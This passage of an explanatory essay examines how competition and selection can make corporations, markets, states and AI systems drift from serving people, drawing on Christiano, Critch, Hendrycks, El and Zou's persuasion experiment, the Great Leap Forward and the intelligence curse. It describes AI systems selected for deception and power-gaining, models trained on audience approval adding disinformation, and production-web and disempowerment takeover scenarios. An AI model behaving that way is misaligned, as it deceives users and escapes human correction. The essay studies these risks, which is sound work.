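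Alexander thinks the same thing happens wherever competitors can get ahead by sacrificing something else they care about. Those who make the sacrifice prosper, and the rest copy them or drop out. Everyone's relative position ends up about the same as before, but what they sacrificed is gone. For example, a clothing manufacturer might like to pay its workers more, but rivals that paid less would undercut its prices.

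The fish farm example first appeared in an FAQ that Alexander wrote against libertarianism. *The Non-Libertarian FAQ* (Slate Star Codex, 2017), a reposted version, argues that nobody can be certain, before looking at the particular case, that markets always work better than governments. It doesn't argue that governments work better.

### How fast careless firms take over

The fish farmers change their behaviour when they see what Steve earns, but a market can drift in the same direction even if no firm ever changes. Suppose careful firms hold 90 percent of a market and grow by 5 percent per period, while careless firms hold 10 percent and grow by 8 percent. The careless firms start out nine times smaller and gain on the careful ones by a factor of 1.08/1.05 each period. The two groups are equal after t periods, where

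(1.08/1.05)<sup>t</sup> = 9, so t = ln 9 / ln(1.08/1.05) ≈ 78.

After another 78 periods, the careless firms hold 90 percent, even though the careful firms have grown by 5 percent in every period.

Imitation makes this much faster. If 2 percent of the careful firms' business switches to careless methods each period, the two groups are equal after about 21 periods instead of 78.

Now suppose that courts make careless firms pay for the damage they do, and that this takes three points off their growth. Both groups then grow by 5 percent, and the careless share stays at 10 percent. If the penalty is only two points, careless firms still gain share, but more slowly, and the two groups reach equal size after about 232 periods. If it is more than three points, the careless share shrinks. Liability can therefore stop careless firms from gaining share even if carelessness remains profitable, as long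 as it removes their growth advantage.

It also has to arrive in time. Suppose the law takes ten years to impose the three-point cost, and that nobody imitates anybody:

| Length of one period | Time until the groups are equal | Careless share when the law arrives |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 78 years | 13% |
| One quarter | 19.5 years | 26% |
| One month | 6.5 years | 77% |

The shares depend only on how much faster one group grows than the other, so it doesn't matter that no real market could grow by 8 percent a month for ten years. The law stops the drift in all three cases, but in the last one it comes too late, because careless firms already dominate and can lobby against anything stricter. Wiener's bottle factory had the same problem on a smaller scale, since the owner's correction was right but came six months late.

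The example assumes that being careful slows a firm down. If customers prefer reliable products, careful firms may grow faster, and competition would then spread carefulness. So we can conclude little from the existence of competition without knowing which firms it rewards, by how much, and how soon anyone can change those rewards.

### Winning Bob's vote

Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, describes how a drift of this kind could end in disaster without any AI system suddenly seizing power. He calls this first scenario "going out with a whimper". (His second involves AI systems that seek influence for themselves, much as in the arguments about instrumental convergence.)

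The first scenario starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and see which ones work. Trial and error is much less useful for advising Bob on whether Alice would help create the kind of society he wants, because no quick result shows whether the advice was good. Similarly, it is easier to reduce the number of reported crimes than to prevent crime. Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap, because it can search an enormous number of strategies for those that raise a measurable score.

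At first, higher scores come with progress toward the goals. Later, companies increase their profits mostly by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and police forces keep complaints down by suppressing them. People notice, improve the measures and ban the worst abuses, which works for a while. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for people to correct by unaided reasoning, so they use automated systems that also pursue measurable goals.

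Competition explains why nobody stops. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily, and a company that waits for people to understand each decision falls behind one that doesn't. People may never all agree that something has gone wrong, partly because they do get richer for a while. Christiano grants that there would be legitimate arguments about whether the AI systems' purposes were much worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials.

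Most of the early steps in this story are familiar from Goodhart's law and from ordinary companies. The claim that correction will fail is more doubtful, because AI can help a regulator search a million documents as easily as it can help a company write them, so supervision might keep up. But companies see immediately whether they are making money, whereas a regulator can go years without finding out whether a rule worked. Regulators may therefore improve more slowly, though the scenario doesn't include an estimate of how much.

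### The production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells a more specific story about companies. Software that helps managers make profitable decisions becomes good enough to replace most managers. Companies that don't adopt it fall behind. The automated companies trade mainly with each other, because they can negotiate faster than people can, and some of them build robots and better management software. Together they form a "production web" that needs nothing from any company outside it.

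For years this looks like a success, because goods are cheap and plentiful and workers who lose their jobs get generous retirement packages. Low prices also make the companies hard to challenge in court, because antitrust law tends to look for harm to consumers. By the time people agree that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, the factories are well defended and everyone depends on them. The companies then gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

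Critch tells the story several times with different details, such as engineers losing their jobs before managers, or banks automating instead of dropping out. His main point is that every version ends the same way. He compares the process to a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it doesn't much matter who is in front. Persuading the whole group to eat somewhere else can even be easier than persuading one member. Similarly, shutting down one reckless company wouldn't stop the production web, because another would take over its role. He therefore recommends reducing the pressure to compete as well as making individual AI systems safe.

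The disaster in Critch's story needs misaligned AI as well as competition. A company whose AI served its shareholders would also be fully automated, trade at full speed and produce as much as its rivals. Its shareholders need to breathe, so it is hard to see why the company would spend their wealth on destroying the air. But in the story, the companies' true objectives are opaque products of training that nobody chose.

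The objection is a good one, but it has two gaps. Shareholders may be happy with a company that harms people who own no shares, as with the factory upstream of the town. And an AI system that reliably serves its owners may be slower or more expensive than one that only appears to, because somebody has to check it. If checking lowers growth by three points, the worked example applies and the firms that skip the checks take over the market, whereas competition gives firms no reason to skip checks that cost nothing and don't slow growth. Much of the disagreement about the production web is therefore about how much it costs to keep an AI system aligned.

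### Selection among AI systems

Dan Hendrycks applied the idea of selection to the AI systems themselves in his 2023 paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Evolution by natural selection needs variation, inherited traits, and differences in how successfully the variants spread. AI systems meet all three conditions, because developers release many versions, build new ones from old ones, and drop those that don't catch on. Hendrycks argues that competition among companies and militaries will favour AI agents that replace people, deceive others and gain power, even if most developers would prefer something else. He recommends giving AI agents better motivations, restricting what they can do, and building institutions that reward cooperation.

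The three conditions are so easy to meet that even breakfast cereals meet them. They imply that selection will happen, but not that it will favour deception or gaining power. Which traits it favours depends on who does the selecting and what they can observe. If customers choose AI systems and can tell how well they behave, selection favours good behaviour, as it did when people bred friendly dogs, but if customers can judge only how helpful a system seems, it favours seeming helpful. Hadfield and Koh's self-copying machines take over for a similar reason.

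### Models that learn to win an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested the effects of training language models on audience approval. It used two small open models with about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for real political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. The prompts included an instruction to stay faithful to the source material.

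For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two messages. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then played an audience of 20 characters, who commented on the messages and chose between them. In the simpler training method, the model learned to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred. In the other, called text feedback, it also learned to predict the audience's comments. After training, GPT-4o checked messages about new products, candidates and articles for several kinds of bad behaviour.

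These are the results for text feedback. The win rate is how often the audience preferred the trained model to the original one, so 50 percent means no improvement:

| Task | Model | Win rate | Problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
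| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The paper's most striking figure is a 188.6 percent rise in disinformation on social media, where Qwen's rate went from 1.66 to 4.79 percent of posts, or about three more posts in every hundred. Llama's rate on the same task fell by more than a quarter, even though its posts became more popular. Populist language in campaign statements was much more common to begin with and rose by about two or three percentage points for each model.

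The paper's abstract pairs gains with harms, but only the social media figures come from the same model trained in the same way. For sales, both figures are Llama's, but the 6.3 percent increase in sales comes from the simpler training method and the 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing comes from text feedback. With the simpler method, deceptive marketing rose by 5.7 percent. For elections, the abstract combines Llama's 4.9 percent gain in votes with Qwen's rises of 22.3 percent in disinformation and 12.5 percent in populism. The same training gained Qwen only 2.4 points. In the version of Llama that gained 4.9 points, disinformation rose more, by 26.2 percent, and populism rose less, by 8.5 percent. The "increase in sales" means that the trained model had a 56.3 percent win rate against the original, not that it sold 6.3 percent more goods.

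The tests for harm were fairly crude. A message counted as disinformation if it included any number that wasn't in the source, even a true one. Some cases were clearly bad, such as a post that gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the article reported at least 78, and a sales pitch that invented a silicone watch case. El and Zou compared 100 verdicts with human judgements and found good agreement for most of the tests, though the one for encouraging unsafe behaviour missed a fair number of cases.

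A simulated audience has more serious limits. When El and Zou described the characters by age, income and education instead of by personality, the trained models still won more often, and misrepresentation and populism rose again. But disinformation in elections didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches, in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the simulation was a reasonable guide to which pitch sounds better. But those people never received the products, so they couldn't discover that a watch case advertised as silicone was made of something else. Neither they nor the simulated customers could return a product, leave a bad review or sue. El and Zou suggest that real users might punish invented claims.

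The experiment is therefore best read as a test of one part of the archetype. It shows that selecting for approval can, but doesn't always, increase dishonesty even when the instructions forbid it. It can't show how far the dishonesty would go in a real market, because it leaves out nearly everything that usually stops a dishonest seller.

### Why the coffee isn't poisonous

Alexander lists several things that hold competition back, one of which is that firms usually have to please their customers. He also explains how this can fail, in an example that *Moloch*, a response to his essay, takes up. Coffee growers discover a pesticide that raises their yields but makes coffee drinkers ill. If the drinkers don't know about the pesticide and the government hasn't yet banned it, growers can sell people coffee without serving them well.

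Competition has not made most coffee unsafe to drink. *Perfect Competition*, another reply to Alexander, accepts that perfect competition would destroy everything except what firms compete on, but argues that real competition must be imperfect because plenty of value remains. It adds that robust but imperfect competition is good and necessary. This is a fair correction to anyone who thinks all markets work like the fish farms. It is less reassuring about the future, because AI might remove some of the imperfections, such as slow imitation or employees who refuse instructions.

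Ordinary markets work well largely because prices reward firms for making what people want with fewer resources, which doesn't require anyone to be kind. Reputation also penalizes cheating, if customers find out soon enough. Suppose an honest seller earns $1 on each of a customer's 20 visits, while a cheat earns $3 a visit until the customer notices and leaves. The cheat earns more only if the customer takes at least seven visits to notice. Cheating would therefore rarely pay for a restaurant that serves bad food, but it might for an adviser whose mistakes take a decade to show up.

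Liability and regulation cover harms that customers can't see or that fall on somebody else. AI companies also set their own limits. El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on the election task through OpenAI's service, which rejected the job as unsafe. They had no such problem with the sales or social media tasks.

People may also be less selfish than the story assumes. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that niceness can win if people are 95 percent selfish instead of 100 percent. If that means valuing a dollar of someone else's money at 5 cents, it isn't enough to save the lake. A farmer who disconnects his filter gains $299 and costs the others $999, which he would count as a loss of about $50. He would keep the filter on only if he valued their money at about 30 cents on the dollar or more. A little niceness helps more when the temptation is smaller, or when nice people can identify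 selfish people and refuse to deal with them.

### When rival biases cancel out

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) proves that competition can, under certain conditions, make AI systems serve their users better than any one developer intended. In the paper's example, a doctor consults several AI models, each made or sponsored by a drug company. Each model favours better treatments, but also its sponsor's drug.

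Suppose that for a particular patient, drug C is slightly better than A or B, and that each model adds 0.3 to the value of its own company's drug:

| Who is valuing the drugs | Drug A | Drug B | Drug C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor, if fully informed | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Model from A's maker | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Model from B's maker | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Model from C's maker | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
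| Average of all three models | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Average without C's maker | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.6 |

The average of the three models is the doctor's own valuation plus 0.1 for every drug, which doesn't affect the ranking. In general, let u(a, y) be the value to the user of taking action a when the state of the world is y, and let U<sub>i</sub>(a, y) be its value to provider i. The condition is that there are non-negative weights w<sub>i</sub> and a constant c for which

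|w<sub>1</sub>U<sub>1</sub>(a, y) + ... + w<sub>k</sub>U<sub>k</sub>(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action and state, with ε small. Mathematicians would say that the user's valuation lies close to the *convex hull* of the providers' valuations. None of the models has to be well aligned.

This helps the user because any decision that is better for the doctor also raises the weighted average of the providers' valuations. When better information would improve her decision, at least one provider must therefore gain, and that provider has an incentive to supply the information. Collina and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium, where no provider can do better by changing its model alone, the user does as well as she would with a perfectly aligned model, provided that such a model could have led her to the best decision. They prove similar results for a user who chooses somewhat imperfectly,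 and for one who tries all the models and then signs up with the best.

They also checked whether the condition is plausible. In one experiment, they asked a model to judge 1,000 ethical scenarios using a prompt that stood in for a person's values. They then made 100 reworded versions of the prompt to represent imperfectly aligned AI systems. The best mixture of those systems matched the original judgements substantially better than any single one. They found much the same with film ratings and people's answers to opinion polls.

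The bottom row of the drug table shows how the condition can fail. If C's maker has no model on the market, drug C doesn't rank first under any weighting of the other two models. More importantly, mixing models can't remove a bias they all share. If every provider wants the doctor to prescribe some drug when the patient only needs rest, no rival has a reason to recommend rest.

We would expect the traps that Alexander describes to produce shared bias, because they push every competitor in the same direction. In El and Zou's sales and election tasks, both models became less accurate, so a customer who compared the two wouldn't have escaped the problem. The theorem also assumes that the user understands how each model behaves, or can at least measure how well each would serve her. This is easiest for goals that Christiano calls easy to measure. So the result is a good argument for having many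 different AI providers, but it doesn't make liability or regulation unnecessary.

### A filter pact for AI companies

AI companies may face a trap like the fish farmers'. Critch cites research that found competition has sometimes raised safety standards, but he also describes a race to the bottom in which any AI company that tries to keep its standards falls behind. Like a farmer who keeps his filter on, a company that slowed down alone would be at a disadvantage, because it would lose customers and staff to the others. The natural solution is therefore an agreement among the companies.

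Agreements between competitors are legally risky, however. Competitors who agree to produce less usually do so to raise prices, which antitrust law exists to prevent. A pact to slow down for safety could also protect the companies that are already ahead. A law requiring every company to take the same precautions would avoid the legal risk, because companies that obey a law aren't making an agreement with each other.

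Without such a law, companies could still promise to follow common safety standards and let outside auditors check them. Auditors could address a weakness of the fish farmers' pact by revealing who has disconnected a filter. But a voluntary pact would have no equivalent of the $299 fine. A company that broke its promise might lose some goodwill with customers and the government, but nobody knows whether that would outweigh the advantage of moving faster. Audits cost a large company little compared with delaying a product, so a company that agreed to them might still refuse to give up much growth. A pact or law in one country would also not restrain foreign competitors, and a government that fears falling behind in an arms race may not want its companies to slow down.

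## The state as a misaligned optimizer

A government could have saved the lake in Alexander's example by fining every farmer who disconnected a filter. People often look to the state to restrain companies and markets in this way, and it often succeeds. But a state is also a large organization, whose leaders may use it to increase its revenue, its military strength or their own time in office. This happens partly through planning and partly through selection, since states that lose wars or run out of money tend to be replaced by others.

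### An artificial man

The idea of the state as an artificial agent goes back at least to 1651, when the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes described it in *Leviathan* as an "artificial man", bigger and stronger than the natural men who build it for their protection. In his analogy, officials are its joints, reward and punishment are its nerves, and the people's safety is its business. The people's safety is the objective its builders intend, but nothing in the design guarantees that the state will pursue it.

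In *The Handover*, the political theorist David Runciman (2023) builds on this picture to compare states and corporations with AI. He disagrees with the historian George Dyson's suggestion that Hobbes's state is an early thinking machine, because Hobbes never credited the state with any intelligence of its own and thought that crowds and parliaments were usually stupider than their members. Hobbes preferred monarchy, even though a king might be an idiot, because the state was supposed to work whoever was in charge. According to Runciman, the state is superhuman in its reach, since ordinary people make its decisions but the consequences are far larger than any of them could produce alone.

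A state can be dangerous with no more intelligence than its officials have, unlike the paperclip maximizer, whose danger comes from extraordinary intelligence. Runciman credits modern states and corporations with what he calls the "First Singularity", when growth took off after millennia of near stagnation and life expectancy more than doubled. The same organizations also fought world wars and exploited colonies.

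### Governing by simplified measures

Officials can tax, conscript or help only the people they know about. In *Seeing Like a State*, the political scientist James C. Scott calls a society *legible* when it is arranged so that officials can record and compare its parts from a distance. Permanent surnames, standard weights and land registers all make a society more legible. Scott compares such records to abridged maps, which include only what interests the official. Unlike ordinary maps, these records can change what they describe, because the state can enforce them.

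In an essay for Cato Unbound, Scott describes a French tax from the 1790s that charged households by the number of their doors and windows. That number was a clever proxy for the size of a house, since an inspector only had to walk around it and count. Peasants responded by building houses with as few openings as possible, and their health suffered for more than a century.

Scott's other main example is forestry in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony. Foresters replaced mixed woodland with straight rows of trees of a single species and age, which were easy to count, fell and sell. For nearly a century this gave steady yields at low cost. Then the trees exhausted the soil that the old forest had built up, growth declined, and the uniform stands proved vulnerable to storms and disease. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommender follows the same pattern of early gain and later loss, as the optimizer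 uses up whatever the measure omits.

Scott accepts that governments also need simplification for public health and relief for the poor. He argues that a full-scale disaster requires four things together: simplified records, overconfidence in scientific planning, an authoritarian government willing to impose its plans by force, and a society too weak to resist. One of his examples is the Great Leap Forward in China.

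### The harvest of 1958

Mao Zedong's government launched the Great Leap Forward in 1958 to overtake Britain's industrial output within fifteen years. It combined farms into huge communes and moved labour into industry and construction. *China's Great Leap* (An, Li and Yang, 2001) reports that the agricultural workforce shrank by 38 million in a year. The plan could work only if farming became far more productive, and officials who wanted to please Mao reported that it had.

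*Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) describes how the claims grew. In early June, a commune in Henan province reported a wheat harvest equivalent to 15 tons per hectare. By late September, the highest claim was 64 tons. Guangdong province claimed about 450 tons of rice per hectare, while a very good modern harvest is around 10. All 22 provinces in the paper's data exaggerated their total output, including Jilin by 13 percent, Sichuan by 100 percent and Shandong by 308 percent.

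The national figure for 1958 came down only slowly:

| Figure for the 1958 grain harvest | Million tons |
|---|---|
| Forecast during 1958 | 525 |
| First official estimate | 375 |
| Revised estimate, August 1959 | 250 |
| Revised estimate, 1979 | 200 |

The 1957 harvest had been 195 million tons, and the first harvest of the Great Leap Forward was probably 2 or 3 percent larger. The leaders knew that some of the reports were inflated. In November 1958 the vice premier in charge of agriculture allowed for exaggeration, estimated the harvest at 425 million tons, and guaranteed Mao at least 375 million.

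The government believed it had more grain than it could store, so it encouraged farmers to grow other crops, and the area sown with grain fell by 13 percent in two years. State procurement rose from 46 million tons in 1957 to 64 million in 1959, even though the 1959 harvest was 15 percent smaller than the previous year's. The state's share of the harvest rose from 24 percent to about 38 percent over the same period. Net grain exports reached 4.16 million tons in 1959, the highest of the 1950s and 1960s. The grain left in the countryside fell from 273 kilograms per person in 1957 to 182 in 1960. Estimates of deaths from the famine range from 16 to 30 million.

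In Guangshan county, for example, a false harvest report turned an ordinary grain tax into a lethal one. Officials reported a harvest of 239,280 tons when the real one was 88,392. They set the levy at 75,500 tons, which was 32 percent of the reported harvest but 85 percent of the real one. When the peasants could hand over only 62,500 tons, officials began a brutal campaign against people they accused of hiding the rest.

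The damage carried over into the next season, because starving peasants were too weak to plant and harvest properly. An and colleagues estimate that excessive procurement caused 52 percent of the fall in grain output, moving labour and land out of grain farming 29 percent, and bad weather, which the official account blamed, about 16 percent.

### What the leaders knew

Fan and colleagues tested whether the central government knew about the famine by comparing its decisions with those of provincial officials. The centre decided how much grain to take out of each province, while provincial officials decided how much of the procured grain to sell back to the villages. In 1959 provincial officials were already returning more grain where the famine was worse, but the centre didn't systematically favour the worst-hit provinces until 1961. The centre could adjust when it had good information. After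 floods in 1954, for example, it cut procurement in Hubei province from 1.95 to 1.5 million tons and sent grain there.

This is good evidence that the centre acted as though it didn't know, but it doesn't show whether the centre was ignorant or refused to listen. A few officials reported shortages in 1959. The centre told them to find their own solutions, and some months later the officials reported that everything was under control. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticized the exaggerated harvest reports that year, Mao removed him, which taught others to keep quiet.

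Most of the usual ways to discover a shortage were also missing. The government had closed the private grain markets, so rising prices could not reveal one, and it controlled the newspapers. The head of the national statistics bureau advised his provincial colleagues to report whatever pleased their local leaders but keep the true figures in case someone asked for them later.

The government finally changed course after people went to see conditions in the countryside for themselves. In late 1960 Mao asked his bodyguards to visit their home villages and report what they saw, and in early 1961 his deputy Liu Shaoqi spent two months in his home region. The government then imported 5.8 million tons of grain in a year and sent workers back to farming. Its leaders, like the owner of Wiener's bottle factory, could have stopped at any time but learned too late that they should.

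### Arming because others might

Even a well-informed government that serves its own people faithfully can do harm if it has rivals. Suppose two countries each want to spend 10 on weapons for their own reasons, plus 80 percent of whatever the other spends. They settle at 50 each, because 10 + 0.8 × 50 = 50. Neither has gained an advantage over the other, and each has lost 40 that it could have spent on something else.

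Fear of what a rival might have makes this worse. If one country consistently overestimates the other's spending by 10, its own spending rises from 50 to about 72. The other country responds by raising its spending from 50 to about 68, even though it has made no mistake. Inspections can help even before anyone agrees to disarm, because they remove the error.

States face the same problem as the fish farmers, but no government above them can fine them. They have to rely on treaties, inspections and the threat of retaliation, which sometimes work. Washington and Moscow have dismantled most of the nuclear weapons they held in the mid-1980s, though they kept enough to destroy each other.

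Rivalry can also affect how states treat their own people. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays on AI and political power, borrows an argument from *Anarchy as Architect* (McInnes et al., 2024). States can only keep forms of society that are strong enough to survive among the others, and new technology changes which forms are strong. Bronze, for example, was scarce, so bronze weapons favoured a small warrior elite in chariots. Iron was plentiful enough to arm a large part of the population, and mass infantry replaced the elite, power spread more widely, and economic inequality fell.

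Invented numbers show how a technology that makes better societies possible could still leave people worse off. Suppose a state survives only if its strength is within 2 points of the strongest form available:

| Form of society | Welfare | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial autocracy | 3 | 7 |
| Industrial democracy | 7 | 10 |
| Automated democracy | 9 | 12 |
| Automated autocracy | 2 | 15 |

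Before automation, only the industrial democracy survives, so competition benefits the people who live there. After automation, only the automated autocracy survives, and welfare falls from 7 to 2, even though an automated democracy would be the best place to live. If states could survive while 3 points behind their strongest rival, the automated democracy would survive too. Alliances and nuclear deterrence widen the gap that a country can survive, and Costa Rica has managed without an army since 1948.

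The numbers also depend on an automated autocracy being stronger, and nobody knows whether it would be. The Great Leap Forward weakened China because its government had silenced the people who could have corrected it. But governments already feel pressure to keep up. In 2024, the top recommendation from a commission that advises the US Congress on China was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most valuable work better than people can.

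### A ruler who doesn't need the people's work

An and colleagues also built a mathematical model of the Great Leap Forward, in which the planner aims only to maximize industrial output. The planner feeds peasants only because hungry peasants grow less. If its beliefs are accurate and it is reasonably patient, even this planner keeps them strong enough to work. Famine follows when the planner expects communes to raise farm productivity by 40 percent but they lower it by 5 percent. Like the alien in Taylor's example who wants only gold, this planner has a reason to look after people only while it needs their work.

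Political scientists have studied a version of this problem in countries that depend on oil or minerals. A *rentier state* gets most of its income from such resources rather than from taxing its people. The *resource curse* is the tendency of countries with abundant resources to have worse government, slower growth or more poverty than others. For example, the Democratic Republic of Congo has minerals worth an estimated $24 trillion, but nearly three quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

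A simple model shows what a selfish ruler would spend on the public. Let g be spending on things like schools, roads and clinics, and let people produce a√g, where a is the productivity of their labour. The ruler takes a share t of this in tax, receives R from other sources such as oil, and keeps whatever is left after paying for g:

t·a·√g + R − g

A little more spending brings in t·a/(2√g) in extra tax for each unit it costs. The ruler stops when that equals 1, so the best choice is g = (t·a/2)². With a tax rate of 0.4, this gives:

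| Productivity a | Public spending g | Output | Tax revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 20 | 8 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.8 | 0.32 |

When productivity falls by 80 percent, public spending falls by 96 percent. Even at a productivity of 10, the ruler spends only 4, although spending 25 would maximize output after costs. The ruler underspends because they pay the whole bill but collect only 40 percent of the benefit.

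The answer doesn't depend on the windfall R, because a school that pays for itself through taxes still does so after the ruler strikes oil. In this model, spending therefore falls only because labour loses its value. The model is just an illustration, and it leaves out politics and any benefits of health and education other than higher earnings.

If oil harms a country whose people could still do valuable work, it must do so in some other way. For instance, oil revenue may let the ruler keep people quiet with low taxes. If the tax rate drops from 0.4 to 0.1 while productivity stays at 10, the best g falls from 4 to 0.25. The ruler may also fear that educated citizens would want a say in government.

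### The dispute over oil and democracy

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that countries more reliant on oil exports tended to be more authoritarian, both inside and outside the Middle East. He found some support for three explanations. Governments with oil money can reduce the demand for democracy through low taxes and patronage and can afford stronger security forces, and growth based on oil may not bring the social changes that usually accompany rising incomes.

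Comparisons between countries can be misleading, though. A weak or repressive government may have scared off every other industry, so that bad government caused the dependence on oil and not the reverse. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2009) therefore follows individual countries over long periods, using data from as far back as 1800, and finds that they didn't become less democratic as they came to depend more on resources.

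Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2012) that such a long period hides a turning point. Oil became an obstacle to democracy only after the 1970s, when many governments took control of their oil industries from foreign companies and began keeping most of the profits. The effect also varies by region. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites work by Thad Dunning showing that oil-rich countries in Latin America have been more democratic on average than their neighbours, and that dictatorships there were more likely to become democracies if they had oil.

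Ross's later review, *Politics of the Resource Curse*, concludes that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some kinds of corruption. That seems about as much as the evidence supports. Oil has probably helped many autocrats stay in power in recent decades, but it doesn't reliably turn democracies into dictatorships.

Norway is the best-known counter-example. About 30 percent of its government's revenue comes from oil, and its oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per citizen, yet it has remained a stable democracy with excellent public services. But Norway already had free elections, honest officials and an active press when it found oil. Drago and Laine cite the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who doubts that countries in a very different position could copy Norway.

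Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two countries without free elections, also turned out very differently. Each had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had been ruled by a single autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared the two countries, argue that oil-rich autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt.

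The model can include this kind of pressure. Suppose that public spending also brings the ruler political support worth v√g, because voters could otherwise remove them or crowds could storm the palace. The best choice becomes g = ((t·a + v)/2)²:

| Political pressure | g when a = 10 | g when a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (v = 0) | 4 | 0.16 |
| Strong (v = 4) | 16 | 5.76 |

A ruler under strong political pressure still spends more on people who produce very little than an unthreatened ruler spends on productive people. Political power can therefore make up for people's loss of economic value, as long as they keep that power.

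### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine argue that AGI would create a similar problem everywhere. In what they call the "intelligence curse", governments and companies lose any incentive to invest in people once they can get what they need from AI. Today, a government that wants more revenue has good reason to educate its citizens, keep them healthy and protect their property. If AI did nearly all the work, the government would collect its taxes from AI companies and the firms that use their systems. Drago and Laine suggest watching government accounts for this shift. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of revenue in the average developed country in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 75 percent in Saudi Arabia.

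They also answer the common objection that people will always want humans in some jobs, such as teaching. Parents may well prefer a human teacher, but that doesn't give a government a financial reason to pay for schools, and parents without an income can't pay for them.

They expect the curse to be stronger than the one from oil. Oil runs out, so even an autocrat has some reason to develop other industries, and extracting it takes workers. AI has neither limit once robots are good enough. The spending model supports this, because oil leaves people's labour as valuable as before, while AI that replaced workers would lower a itself. The dispute over oil therefore can't settle how dangerous AI would be, since countries that coped with a windfall still needed their workers.

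Rivalry between governments would make the problem harder to fix. A government could tax its AI companies and pay everyone an income, but Drago and Laine worry that it would then fall behind governments that put the money into more AI. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, considers a similar scenario, in which AGI concentrates the economy and breaks democratic institutions, but treats it as a tail risk, unlikely but bad enough to deserve attention. Drago and Laine present theirs as the default if nobody acts, though they deny that it is inevitable.

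Abundance may be the best reason to doubt that the default is so bleak. If AI makes a country enormously rich, a government with only a little goodwill could keep everyone comfortable for a tiny share of its income. Drago and Laine accept that this would reduce the harm, but reply that people without power would have no recourse if the goodwill ended, and that neither greed nor rivalry between states has a natural limit.

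### A state is a coalition

States are coalitions of ministries, regions, parties, courts and armies that want different things and often block each other, so treating a state as an optimizer with one objective is a simplification. In 1956, China's premier, Zhou Enlai, argued with Mao for slower industrialization, and other leaders agreed with Zhou. By 1958 Mao had forced Zhou to confess his caution as an error and had purged several provincial leaders. China came to resemble an optimizer with a single objective only after Mao had overcome this opposition. In Scott's account, ambitious planners in parliamentary countries also face opposition, because they have to negotiate with organized citizens, and the result can be useful reform.

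These disasters may reflect particular rulers rather than states in general. The contrast between Oman and Equatorial Guinea shows how much a country's leadership may matter, and a less vain leader than Mao might have asked harder questions about 450 tons of rice. But every system of government will sometimes produce a bad ruler, and elections, courts and a free press limit how long one can repeat the same mistake. Historical cases are therefore better evidence about what happens without those limits than about what states do by nature.

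AI could reduce rulers' need for human soldiers and officials, which limits even dictators. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, members of an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. The provincial officials who sold grain back to starving villages in 1959 kept lying to Beijing, but they probably saved lives. Automated weapons and offices might simply carry out the same orders. In the model, this would lower v as well as a, because a crowd is less of a threat to a ruler whose army can't change sides. Drago and Laine also expect AI to help governments detect nearly every serious threat to their power. They conclude that autocracies with such technology would probably succumb to the curse, and that democracy is probably necessary to escape it.

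Better information could also prevent some disasters. A government that could estimate every harvest from satellite images wouldn't have to rely on county officials' reports, and AI might handle local detail that earlier governments had to leave out. But these abilities would also make it easier to find people or grain hidden from the state. Whether AI soldiers and officials would obey an unlawful order depends on how developers train them and who can retrain them. A legislature could require them to refuse, but that would protect people only if the ruler couldn't secretly replace the model.

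## How economies, states and cultures could stop serving people together

Companies, markets and dictators have so far been restrained by their need for people to work, buy, fight and obey. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people in large part because of this need, and that AI could remove it nearly everywhere. Economies, states and cultures would then drift away from what people want, and each would become less able to correct the others.

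This archetype combines the corporation, the market and the state, and it has no single optimizer. Companies still pursue profit, governments pursue revenue and security, and ideas spread whether people or machines pass them on. People lose influence mainly through selection, because organizations that keep them in roles that machines fill better lose out to those that don't. People could end up with no say even if no AI sought power and every system did what its owner asked.

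### Why institutions serve people at all

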